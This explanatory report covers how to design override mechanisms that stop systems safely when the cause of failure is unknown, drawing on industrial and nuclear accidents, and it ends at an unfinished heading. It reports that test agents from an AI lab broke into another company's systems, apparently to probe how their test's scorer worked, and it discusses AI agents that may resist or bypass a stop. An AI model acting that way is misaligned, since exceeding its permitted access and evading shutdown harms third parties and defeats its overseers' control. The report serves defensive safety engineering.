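# Designing override mechanisms that work when the cause of failure is unknown

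## What an override has to do, and the causes it may face

An override, popularly called a "kill switch", stops a system or forces it into a safe state, whatever its normal controls are doing. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that overrides are standard equipment in refineries and chemical plants, and that recent proposals would require them for artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers usually design an override for a particular failure, but the people who have to use it may not know which failure they are facing.

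Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, was in that position in July 2026. An intruder broke in on July 11 and the company shut it out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes the intruder as an autonomous agent, meaning an AI model with software that lets it act through tools, accounts and networks. By then the company had revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, but it still did not know which model was behind the attack. It guessed that the agent used either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed with prompts or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Both guesses were wrong, as OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the agents were its own, from an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had made the connection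 only the day before, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

The stop worked because a revoked credential is useless to anyone who presents it. Hugging Face had to know where the intruder was and which credentials it held, but not who had sent it or why. (There was a limit to this. Hugging Face could throw the agents off its own machines. It had no way to switch off the agents themselves, which belonged to a company it could not yet name.)

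### One demand, from trigger to safe state

An override has five parts. The trigger is the observation or rule that sets off a stop, and the decision logic turns it into an order. The stop channel carries the order to the final element, the device that stops the system. The safe state is the condition the override leaves the system in, where it does no further harm.

Goteti (2020), in *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, works through an example from a process plant. A vessel normally runs at 3 bar and can bear at most 5. A controller holds the pressure steady by moving a control valve. One day the control valve sticks open and the pressure climbs. At 3.5 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator may or may not deal with it. At 3.75 bar the override comes in:

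1. A second pressure transmitter reads more than 3.75 bar. This is the trigger.
2. A logic solver, which is a relay or a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with the limit and cuts the current to a shutoff valve.
3. The wiring to that valve is the stop channel. It works by losing its signal, a design called de-energize-to-trip, so a severed cable also causes a stop.
4. The shutoff valve, which stays open only while it has current, closes. It is the final element.
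5. With the valve shut the pressure stops rising, and the vessel is in its safe state. (Choosing that state is a problem of its own, since some systems are more dangerous stopped than running.)

If all this fails, a mechanical relief valve opens at 4 bar.

The sequence also has to close the right valve in time to prevent the accident. Goteti defines the process safety time as the time between the original failure and the accident that follows if the override does nothing. The rise to 3.75 bar takes up part of that time, and the transmitter, the logic solver and the valve each take up more.

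No part of the override identifies the stuck control valve as the cause. A bug in the controller or an intruder who had ordered the valve open would also raise the pressure. In either case, the transmitter would give the same reading and the shutoff valve would close, as long as the override was still intact.

### How this differs from normal control

An override of this kind is a safety-instrumented system. *Safety Instrumented System*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as sensors, logic solvers and final control elements meant to bring a process to a safe state "when predetermined conditions are violated". It is also called an emergency shutdown system or safety interlock system.

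An ordinary control loop also has sensors, logic and valves, but it runs all the time, so when the controller breaks, the pressure drifts and somebody notices. In Goteti's plant the controller fails about once in ten years, so the override may sit idle for a decade. If the override's shutoff valve seizes in the second year, the fault stays hidden until someone tests the valve or the pressure rises. Much of the engineering of overrides therefore concerns hidden faults.

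*Control systems*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds two more differences. It calls for enough independence between the protective system and the normal controls, and treats shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff as connections that a designer has to account for. It also advises against trips that reset themselves. A controller returns to normal as soon as the pressure does, but a tripped override should ordinarily stay tripped until a person resets it.

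### Failing to stop, and stopping for nothing

An override can fail to stop the system when it should, which is a failure on demand, or stop it when there is no need, which is a false stop. The same part can cause either. A pressure transmitter will miss an overpressure if it reads too low and trigger a shutdown of a normally running plant if it reads too high. A shutoff valve can jam open, or it can lose its current and close when nothing is wrong.

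Goteti's figures show how engineers estimate the chance of a failure on demand. Suppose a part develops hidden, dangerous faults at a rate of λ per year, and staff test it every T years. At a time t after a test, the chance that the part has failed is roughly λt, as long as that number is small. Averaged over the whole interval, it comes to λT/2. With a test once a year, the three parts look like this:

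- shutoff valve: λ = 0.1, average chance of failure 0.05
- transmitter: λ = 0.01, average chance of failure 0.005
- logic solver: λ = 0.001, average chance of failure 0.0005

The sum is 0.0555, or about one failure in every 18 demands. The valve accounts for nine-tenths of that, and the computer that makes the decision contributes almost nothing. Goteti's plant needed no more than one failure in 100 demands. Monthly tests would achieve that, and so would a second shutoff valve, placed so that either valve alone can shut off the flow. Both valves would then have to fail, which reduces their share to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and the total to 0.008.

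But the second valve also increases the chance of a needless closure, because either valve can close for no reason. Sensors involve the same tradeoff. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real overpressure and a 1% chance of reporting one that does not exist, and the sensors err independently.

| Sensors needed for a stop | Chance of missing a real overpressure | Chance of a false stop |
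|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Goteti ranks the four arrangements in the same order. With two sensors, a designer can reduce one kind of failure only by accepting more of the other. A third sensor reduces both kinds, which makes two-out-of-three attractive where a false stop is expensive. It does not help the designer choose the trip limit. Lowering the limit from 3.75 bar toward 3 gives the override more time to act, but it also starts to trip on ordinary swings in pressure.

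False stops can do physical harm as well as cost money. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law handles interruption, gives the example of an escalator. Anyone may press the red button, and an unwarranted press can injure riders.

### Four classes of cause

Everything in the table assumes independence, and whether that assumption holds depends on what has gone wrong. Four classes of cause matter here: random hardware faults, design errors, intrusions, and AI systems pursuing goals their operators do not want. Any of them can create the danger that calls for a stop, and any can damage the override. The difficult cases are those in which one cause does both.

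Random hardware faults are the easiest to deal with. Nobody can predict when a part will fail from wear or heat, but engineers can measure how often it happens. Such a fault disables part of the override only by chance. A worn control valve, for example, does not make the shutoff valve more likely to jam, so Goteti can multiply the failure figures together. The controller fails once in ten years, and the improved trip and the relief valve each fail on one demand in 100, so the vessel should rupture about once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01).

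A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, a procedure or some other part of the system, and it can be eliminated only by changing whatever contains the mistake. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, uses software bugs as its example. The bug exists from the start, and the failure occurs when particular input data activate it. Three identical sensors with the same bug will therefore fail together on the same input, and two-out-of-three voting then gives no more protection than a single sensor. This is one form of common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly separate protections. Goteti acknowledges that there is no mathematical model for systematic failures and that the calculated chance of failure on demand covers only random hardware faults, so the 0.0555 above excludes systematic failures.

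Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the 34 control-system incidents that HSE examined for *Out of control* (2003), according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Changes after commissioning caused another 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation 6%. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE maintains that its findings still apply. An override with a bad specification can fail to prevent an accident even when every part works perfectly. For example, a trip set at 3.75 bar won't protect a vessel that corrosion has weakened enough to burst at 3.5 bar.

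An intruder chooses which part to disable. Someone with access to the plant's computers might raise the trip limit, or freeze the transmitter's reading at 3 bar, and then open the control valve. The multiplication that gave 100,000 years no longer applies, because one person has caused both the demand and the failure. Intruders can also leave the override intact and use it to cause a false stop. The process industry addressed security fairly late. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the consolidated text of the international standard for safety-instrumented systems, lists security risk assessment among the requirements that were new in the second edition, thirteen years after the first.

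An AI system may interfere with the override because a stop would leave its task unfinished. It can do this without malice or a wish to survive, since a system that is good at getting around obstacles may treat the stop as another obstacle. According to Perez, AI agents are new in that a sufficiently capable one can bypass or resist an interruption, and engineers do not yet have a robust solution. Unlike most intruders, such a system starts with access that its operators gave it. It may also do harm without touching the override, in which case an ordinary stop will work, but a designer who does not know the cause in advance can't count on that.

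The Hugging Face incident falls into two of these classes. It was an intrusion for Hugging Face and, for OpenAI, a case of AI systems pursuing a goal that their operators did not want, since nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI first said the agents were after the solutions to the test. Perez cites a later investigation by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents mostly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face had expelled the agents well before either explanation existed.

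Human error accompanies all four classes of cause, so it is not listed separately. People write bad specifications, skip the test that would have found a worn valve, and leave passwords where intruders can find them. HSE's *Maintenance error* lists safety features left disconnected and instrument set-points wrongly set among the common failures, and either can disable a well-designed override. A person often also serves as the override's trigger or decision logic. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action about one time in ten, and accepts one in 100 only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. For people under stress, Goteti puts the failure rate between 50% and 100%.

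Perez describes a case from February 2026 in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station and was caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. In this report's terms, that was a failure on demand, and it did not require a broken part.

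### What can be indifferent to the cause

Feldgoise and colleagues hold that different types of AI incident will require different kill switches. Cutting off an account or a network address may stop someone misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader measures and coordination between the organizations that control them. Choosing well among these measures seems to require diagnosing the incident, and there may be no time to do that. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that people have to decide when to pull the lever, potentially before they have all the information.

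The pressure trip and the revoked credentials suggest that a diagnosis is sometimes unnecessary. A shutoff valve closes the same way no matter who or what opened the control valve. But it closes only if the transmitter's reading is accurate and the order to close gets through, and an intruder or a capable AI system may have interfered with both. A designer therefore has to work out which parts of an override can be made to work whatever the cause of the failure.

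## Choosing the state in which the system stops

In Goteti's pressure vessel, the safe state was a closed shutoff valve. A safe state is harder to choose for other systems. A town whose water pumps stop will eventually run out of water, and a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat long after its chain reaction has ended. A designer who cannot know the cause of a failure in advance needs a state that is safe whatever the cause. The equipment will do something on its own when power, signals or orders stop arriving, so the designer also has to decide what that will be.

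### Stopping by losing power

Goteti's shutoff valve is de-energize-to-trip, meaning that a spring closes it when it loses current. A blown fuse or a technician who unplugs the wrong rack therefore closes it just as the logic solver does. The designer does not have to foresee how the current might be lost, because any loss of current closes the valve.

The protection covers only causes that cut the current. If a software bug or an intruder keeps the logic solver's output switched on, the valve stays open. It also stays open if it has seized or its spring has broken. Every serious dip in the power supply also causes a false stop.

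De-energize-to-trip is common practice in the process industry, but IEC 61511, the industry's standard for safety-instrumented systems, does not require it. The standard also accepts devices that need power to act, as long as the designer monitors the circuit for breaks, provides backup power and ensures that someone is alerted to a power loss. Some systems need that option. A carbon dioxide fire extinguisher that discharged whenever the electricity failed could suffocate the people in the room, so designers make these extinguishers discharge only on a powered signal and protect the power supply.

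Cutting the power is also only one way to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three:

- Category 0 is the immediate removal of power from the parts that drive the machine.
- Category 1 is a controlled stop, with power on while the machine slows down and removed once it is at rest.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on afterward.

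An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motor, so a heavy cutting wheel coasts, perhaps for a minute. In a category 1 stop, the motor brakes the wheel within seconds, but only if the motor and its controls still work, and they may be what failed. A common compromise is a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the wheel has stopped. Category 2 suits a robot arm that has to hold a part in place during a pause, but it leaves the machine able to move again, so it is a poor defense against a faulty controller.

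### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

If a device goes to a fixed state when it loses power, how well it works depends on which state the designers chose. Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan suffered a different accident from the one its designers had in mind.

Unit 1 had two cooling systems called isolation condensers, A and B, which needed no pumps. Steam rose from the reactor through a pipe to a tank of cold water, condensed there and flowed back. Each system had four motor-driven valves, two inside the containment (the sealed vessel around the reactor) and two outside. The condensers could run for about eight hours without AC power or an outside water supply, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017), a subcommittee's record and not the council's official opinion.

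Because the pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, a break in one could have released radioactive material. The designers therefore added a detector that inferred a break from unusually high steam flow and signaled the valves to close. According to *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, a steady direct current ran through the detection circuit, and the detector signaled a break by interrupting it. A loss of DC power interrupted the same current, so it also signaled all four valves to close. This de-energize-to-trip design was sound for a broken pipe. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), the main US study, calls the loss of cooling an unanticipated side effect of the design.

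On March 11, 2011, an earthquake shut down the reactor at 14:46, and both condensers started automatically six minutes later. They cooled the reactor faster than the permitted 55°C per hour, so the operators turned them off at 15:03. The operators then ran system A in short spells by opening and closing one valve, 3A, outside the containment. They closed the valve at 15:34. About three minutes later the tsunami flooded the buildings, and Unit 1 lost its AC and DC power.

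Cooling had therefore already paused when the power failed, and the operators could no longer resume it from the control room. The automatic closure made their position worse by also shutting valve 2A, which they had left open, and perhaps the two valves inside the containment, which nobody could reach.

The operators also could not see the closure. Their instruments were dead, and at first they assumed that the condenser was working. Some DC power came back around 18:00, and the panel lamps then showed valve 2A closed, although nobody had closed it. The operators opened 2A and 3A at 18:18, heard and saw steam, and closed 3A again at 18:25 for reasons that remain unclear. By about 18:30 they were convinced that the condenser had failed. TEPCO estimates that core damage began at about 18:50. The site's emergency center did not fully understand that the condenser had failed until about 23:50.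 In the meantime it left unanswered for several hours a request for batteries, which the operators needed to lower the reactor's pressure so that they could pump in water. The National Research Council suggests this may have been because staff at the center believed the reactor still had cooling.

Investigators still disagree about whether the two inner valves of system A closed. These valves had AC motors and took up to 20 seconds to close. If the detector lost its DC power first, the signal to close was sent while the motors still had power. If the AC power failed first, the valves stayed open. The last reading on the plant's recorder, at 15:36:59, shows them open with their AC supply working, so it doesn't show which supply failed first. The Nuclear Regulation Authority leaves their position undetermined, and thinks that the matching valves in system B probably stayed open because their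 AC supply had already failed. The National Research Council thinks the system A valves closed most of the way. TEPCO later found system A's tank 65% full, against a normal level of about 80%, so the system removed some heat from the reactor, but not much.

The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry rejected the whole account. It argued that DC power could not have failed first, because AC power keeps the batteries charged, and that hydrogen from the damaged core had blocked the condenser's tubes. The regulator replied convincingly to the first argument that a flooded DC panel can fail while the AC supply feeding it still works. Only an inspection inside the containment could show the final positions of the valves.

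The Science Council of Japan thinks it would have been better for the valves to stay where they were when the power failed. It points to Unit 2, where the steam-driven cooling system stayed on and ran for about 70 hours, and estimates that an isolation condenser built the same way could have delayed the meltdown in Unit 1 by about eight hours. But according to the council's own appendix, valve 3A was already closed, and this design would have left it closed. The design would have kept the other three valves open, so opening 3A at 18:18 might have restored real cooling. The comparison with Unit 2 is also uncertain. The National Research Council believes that Unit 2's valves stayed open because flooding cut their power before the logic could close them. The operators had also happened to start the system just before the blackout.

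Leaving the valves open would have been the wrong choice if the earthquake had broken a pipe. The safe position was closed for a pipe break and open for a power failure, but the circuit responded to both in the same way.

### A stop that adds power, and one that wears off

The Unit 1 valves went to the wrong state. Stopping a system can also cause harm while the system is moving to the right state, as probably happened at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986.

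A reactor's emergency shutdown pushes rods into the core to absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. At Chernobyl, each of these rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by an advisory group to the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, explains that when a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water below it. When the rod started down, the graphite displaced that water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so for the first part of its 18-second insertion, the rod strengthened the chain reaction at the bottom of the core.

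If the rods had been partly inserted beforehand, a shutdown would have reduced the reaction from the start. On the night of the accident, most of them were near the top, and the reactor was in an unstable state where extra steam also raised the power. The IAEA concludes that the shutdown, which came just before the surge that destroyed the reactor, "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". It leaves open other triggers, such as a failure of the coolant pumps, and asks whether the specific trigger matters when any of them could have caused the accident.

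Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found the effect three years earlier, in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised design changes, but they never came. A proposed limit on withdrawing the rods completely never came into force either. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions would not arise. The final state, with every rod fully in, was safe, but nobody had made sure that the reactor could reach it from every condition it might be in.

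At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, a train was stopped in a state that stayed safe for about an hour. On the night of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked the train, which had 72 tank cars of crude oil, on a slope above the town. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) describes its two kinds of air brake. The automatic brakes come on when the pressure drops in a pipe that runs the length of the train, much as in de-energize-to-trip. The independent brakes, which are only on the locomotives, need air pressure to stay on. The engineer released the automatic brakes, left the independent ones on and set hand brakes on seven vehicles. The railway's instructions called for at least nine on a train of that length and warned crews not to depend on air brakes. The engineer tested the hand brakes without releasing the independent brakes, so the test could not show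 whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train.

The engineer left the lead locomotive idling to keep the air brakes supplied, and it caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel at 23:58, in keeping with the railway's instructions. This put out the fire but also stopped the only compressor still running. Air leaked from the brake pipe at about 1 pound per square inch (psi) per minute, too slowly to trigger an emergency brake application. The pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders fell from 69 psi to 27, and at 00:58 the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph before it derailed in the center of town, where 47 people died.

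The locomotives broke away in two sections and came to rest on an uphill grade beyond the town. About an hour and a half later, with no air left in its brakes, the front section rolled back down and hit the other one.

### Checking each loss against each cause

A designer can look for such problems before building anything. The procedure has three steps:

1. List each supply of power, each signal and each command whose loss would change what the equipment does. Include losses that come one after another, since at Fukushima the position of the valves depended on the order.
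2. Beside each loss, write down which of the four cause classes could produce it.
3. Work out which state the equipment will end up in, what happens on the way there and how long the state will last. Then ask whether all of that is safe under every cause written beside it.

The isolation condenser would have failed the third step. "Loss of DC current in the detection circuit" would have had two possible causes listed beside it, a broken pipe and a power failure, and closing the valves was right only for a broken pipe.

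For an AI agent, the list has to include work already under way. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but Perez notes that such provisions rarely specify what counts as a safe state. He also warns that stopping a system at one point may leave activity running elsewhere.

Suppose an agent runs one zone of a town's water supply. It decides when pumps fill a water tower, sets the chlorine dose and sends instructions to a small controller at the pumping station, which carries them out and stores the agent's schedule for the next day. The tower holds 600 cubic meters and the town uses 50 an hour.

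| What is lost | Causes that could produce the loss | What happens next | Safe under every cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mains power at the station | All four | Pumping and chlorine dosing stop together. The tower supplies the town by gravity. | Yes, for 12 hours if the tower is full |
| Level reading from the tower | All four | The controller stops the pumps. | Yes, for as long as the water lasts |
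| Link between agent and station | All four | The station keeps the last pump setting and chlorine dose. | No. After an intrusion the last dose may be a dangerous one. |
| Agent's permission to act, with tasks still scheduled | Operators withdraw it on suspicion of any of the four | The controller carries out the stored schedule. | No. An intruder or the agent may have written harmful tasks into it. |
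| Agent's permission to act, with instructions already sent | As above | A valve that the agent opened to flush a pipe stays open, because the order to close it never comes. | No, not under any of them |

The first two losses are harmless for a while because the tower takes over from the pumps, whatever made them stop. In the other three, the station keeps following the last instruction it received. That is reasonable after a hardware fault, when the instruction was probably a good one, but it would also suit an intruder, who may have sent that instruction.

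Deleting the schedule can also be unsafe. Suppose the operators stop the agent at 22:00, when the tower holds 240 cubic meters and the pumps are scheduled to start at 02:00. If the stop deletes the schedule and puts nothing in its place, the tower will be empty at about 02:48. Keeping the schedule is right if the agent's server has failed, but it could be disastrous if someone has broken into the server, and at 22:00 the operators may not know which has happened.

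The solution is to change what the station does so that the answer no longer depends on the cause. Each instruction can include a time limit, so that when the agent orders "open for ten minutes", the station's controller closes the valve without needing another instruction. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them apply the same idea to the agent's access. When the operators withdraw the agent's permission, the controller can discard the agent's schedule and follow a simple rule, such as filling the tower whenever it drops below half, at a fixed chlorine dose. This works for all four cause classes as long as neither the agent nor anyone who has taken over its account can edit the rule. If either can, the last three rows of the table go back to "no".

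### When no state is safe under every cause

Sometimes the table has a row that no choice of state will fix. A designer then has to settle for something more complicated than a single stop.

One option is a staged stop, which shuts the system down in an order that keeps each step safe. The category 1 stop is a simple case. In the water zone, a staged stop might close the flushing valves, finish filling the tower and only then turn off the pumps. The weakness is that stages take time and need working equipment, and an intruder or a misbehaving agent can use that time. So the sequence should run on something other than the part under suspicion, with a deadline after which the power goes off regardless. (The deadline is only acceptable if cutting the power is less dangerous than waiting.)

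A reduced mode keeps the essential function running while giving the system fewer ways to do harm. The station's fixed rule is one example. Another would let the agent keep recommending pump times while a person enters each command, though this offers little protection if the person approves every recommendation. A reduced mode needs the same check against the four causes as a full stop. For example, a fixed chlorine dose doesn't help if the dosing pump has broken.

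The third possibility is a separate fallback that can take over the work, so that the main system can stop for any reason. INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2012), a review by the US nuclear industry's safety body, recommends this for accidents that a plant's designers did not plan for. Since nobody can know the sequence of events beforehand, it advises plants to have several ways to keep critical functions going.

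A fallback includes everything between it and the equipment it has to supply. At Fukushima, one emergency generator at Unit 6 survived the tsunami because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood, and it supplied Unit 5 as well. Two more air-cooled generators, belonging to Units 2 and 4, also survived, but the Science Council of Japan records that they were no use because the tsunami had flooded the switchgear connecting them to the plant.

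The state in which the system stops also has to provide every protection the system needs. The spring-loaded safety valves in Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 needed no electricity, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority concludes that they kept opening and closing after the blackout. They released steam, which kept the reactor vessel from bursting, but they could not replace the lost water needed to keep the fuel covered.

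The fallback should be running before the main system stops. At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 3, early on March 13, 2011, the operators were worried about the turbine that drove their last working cooling pump. They shut it down, intending to lower the reactor's pressure and inject water with a fire-protection pump. The valves needed to lower the pressure would not open, and the turbine would not restart. The core had no cooling for more than six hours. The National Research Council lists the failure to check the alternative beforehand as one cause of the accident's severity, although it also doubts that the fire-protection pump could have overcome the pressure in the reactor. TEPCO believes the original pump was delivering too little water even before the operators stopped it.

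The firefighters at Lac-Mégantic could not leave the engine burning. But the train had four other locomotives, all switched off, and an unset hand brake on every tank car. Starting one of those locomotives to keep the air brakes supplied, or setting enough of the hand brakes, could have held the train after the burning engine stopped.

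## Deciding to stop before the cause is known

Once a designer has chosen a safe state, someone or something has to decide when to enter it. Until the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, operators at American nuclear plants were supposed to find out what was wrong before acting on it. Afterward, the regulator had the plants rewrite their emergency procedures so that operators could act before they knew the cause.

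### Emergency procedures after Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The valve was on the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The level in that tank rose even as the reactor lost water, so the operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing what had escaped. About half of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors in the response made it much worse.

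The plant's emergency procedures were named after events. The procedures that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviewed after the accident included one for failure of the pressurizer system and another for loss of reactor coolant. The accident involved both, because coolant was escaping through a valve on the pressurizer. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that workers had to diagnose an accident to find out which steps to take. Even a correct diagnosis didn't help much if the equipment named in the steps was broken.

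Morgenstern, Clausen and colleagues (1981), in *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, advised the NRC that each plant should have a single emergency procedure that starts from symptoms. The final guidelines, NUREG-0899, came out in September 1982, according to the NRC's *Task I.C*. They distinguish two kinds of procedure:

- With an event-oriented procedure, the operator has to diagnose the specific event in order to limit its consequences.
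- With a function-oriented procedure, the operator checks whether a few critical safety functions are adequate and restores any that are not. Nobody has to diagnose the event to keep the plant safe.

The safety functions, such as controlling the chain reaction and removing heat from the core, matter most for keeping radioactive material behind its barriers. Operators judge each function by instrument readings, or symptoms, so engineers also call these procedures symptom-based.

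Removing heat is a good function to follow through. In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, hot water from the core gives up its heat in steam generators, which work only as long as pumps keep them supplied with feedwater. Put together, the examples that Morgenstern and colleagues give run roughly like this:

1. The reactor shuts down automatically. The operators check that the control rods are in and carry out a few immediate actions from memory.
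2. The operator in charge opens the procedure and reads the steps aloud, beginning with a check on the actions done from memory.
3. The operators read the water level in the steam generators. If it is too low, they turn to the part titled "Restore Feedwater Flow".
4. They start an auxiliary feedwater pump and open a path from it to the steam generators.
5. They read the flow meter. A lamp that shows only that the pump received a start signal is not enough. (At Three Mile Island the auxiliary pumps started, but closed valves kept their water out of the steam generators for eight minutes.)
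6. They check that the level in the steam generators is rising. If it isn't, they try another pump or another source of water, and they go on checking.

The steps would be the same whether the level fell because of a worn-out main pump, a software bug or an intruder who had closed a valve. Lochbaum points out that the repeated checks also let operators use a pump that was broken an hour ago but is working now.

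Soon after the change, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* pointed out a weakness in these procedures, which is that very different accidents can share symptoms. A burst steam pipe, for instance, also lowers the level in a steam generator. In that case the operators should cut off its feedwater, because more water would cool the reactor too fast and feed the leak. They can tell the two situations apart by checking the pressure in that steam generator. This is a kind of diagnosis, but only of the plant's condition, and the operators still don't need to know why the pipe burst.

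Control-room operators still diagnose the event, but they can start making the plant safe before they have done so. Morgenstern and colleagues wanted the procedure to do both. The NRC (2007), in its instructions for reviewing new plants, asked for a sequence of steps that "allows mitigation without first having diagnosed the specific event". This helps most in accidents that nobody listed beforehand. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the symptom-based procedures for boiling-water reactors also apply to sequences of events that risk analysts consider extremely unlikely.

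It is hard to establish how much this improved safety. One estimate in the NRC's *Task I.C* is that better procedures of all kinds would reduce core melts at pressurized-water reactors from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 reactor-years, with emergency procedures accounting for about three-quarters of the reduction. But the analysts assumed that staff would make 30% fewer errors, so the estimate is not evidence that they did. The procedures also need working equipment. Lochbaum reports that at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the guidelines for a damaged core had operators turn on hydrogen-removal devices that the owner had stopped testing and maintaining.

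### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, and its attempt to fix the problem added to the loss. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the US markets regulator's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight's programmers had written new code for the router that reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened, that server responded to the setting by running Power Peg. A change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted completed trades, so Power Peg kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

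Senior staff saw huge positions building in one account at the opening. That account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. The router stayed connected while the technology team looked for the cause. The team apparently suspected the new code, which was reasonable because it was first used that day. They removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

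Knight's staff already had the information for a correct diagnosis. Starting at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight did not need a diagnosis to stop, however. A simple comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have shown that something was badly wrong, and the SEC faulted Knight for having no such check. The SEC also found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

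Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices. The firm fixed that desk's system but did not broadly consider whether other systems could also send bad orders. In the SEC's view, Knight reacted too narrowly, preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

In November 2014, workers at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed a dangerous symptom to a fault they knew well. Days earlier, water had mixed with methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic liquid, and cold weather had turned the mixture into a solid plug in a feed pipe. EHS Today's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant* reports that workers spent the night of November 15 spraying the pipe with hot water, tried to start the unit, failed and took a break. Safety News Alert reports that high-pressure alarms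 then appeared on the control consoles. The alarms came from different piping, which carried waste gas to an incinerator.

Liquid had been collecting in that piping for years, and the staff had daily instructions to drain it. An investigator for the CSB, the US chemical accident board, said draining it had become "a normal response". This time the plug had melted unnoticed, and liquid methyl mercaptan was flowing through the feed pipe and into the waste-gas piping. Two workers went to drain it inside the building. About 24,000 pounds of the chemical escaped, and four people died.

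The CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) attributes the release to flawed engineering design and a lack of safeguards, so the misdiagnosis was only one of the causes. Still, a rule based on symptoms might have saved the workers. High pressure in the waste-gas piping, after work on the feed line that night, could have been reason enough to shut off the feed and keep everyone out of the building until somebody had measured the air. DuPont would have needed better gas detection to apply such a rule. It had set the detectors' alarms well above safe exposure limits, and the building had no lights or sirens to warn people inside.

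The Boeing 737 MAX had an override that worked whatever the cause of the failure, but pilots were supposed to diagnose the problem before using it. A flight-control system called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. False sensor readings triggered it in the two crashes that led regulators to ground the aircraft, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Two cockpit switches cut power to the motors that moved the stabilizer, regardless of what was commanding them. But the instruction to use the switches was in a checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", so the crew first had to recognize that they had one.

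Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately identify the push and immediately act, and would turn to the checklist if the problem persisted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). It tested the assumption in simulators with highly trained test pilots, but showed them only one alert, as The Daily Herald reports. The crews in the accidents faced several alarms at once. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigator, urged the country's aviation regulator to act on this gap. (The NTSB stressed that it was not analyzing the actions of the pilots themselves.)

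The Lion Air crew never used the procedure, although the crew of the same plane's previous flight had used it in similar circumstances, according to AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience*. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand, so they turned the power back on.

### When a diagnosis is worth waiting for

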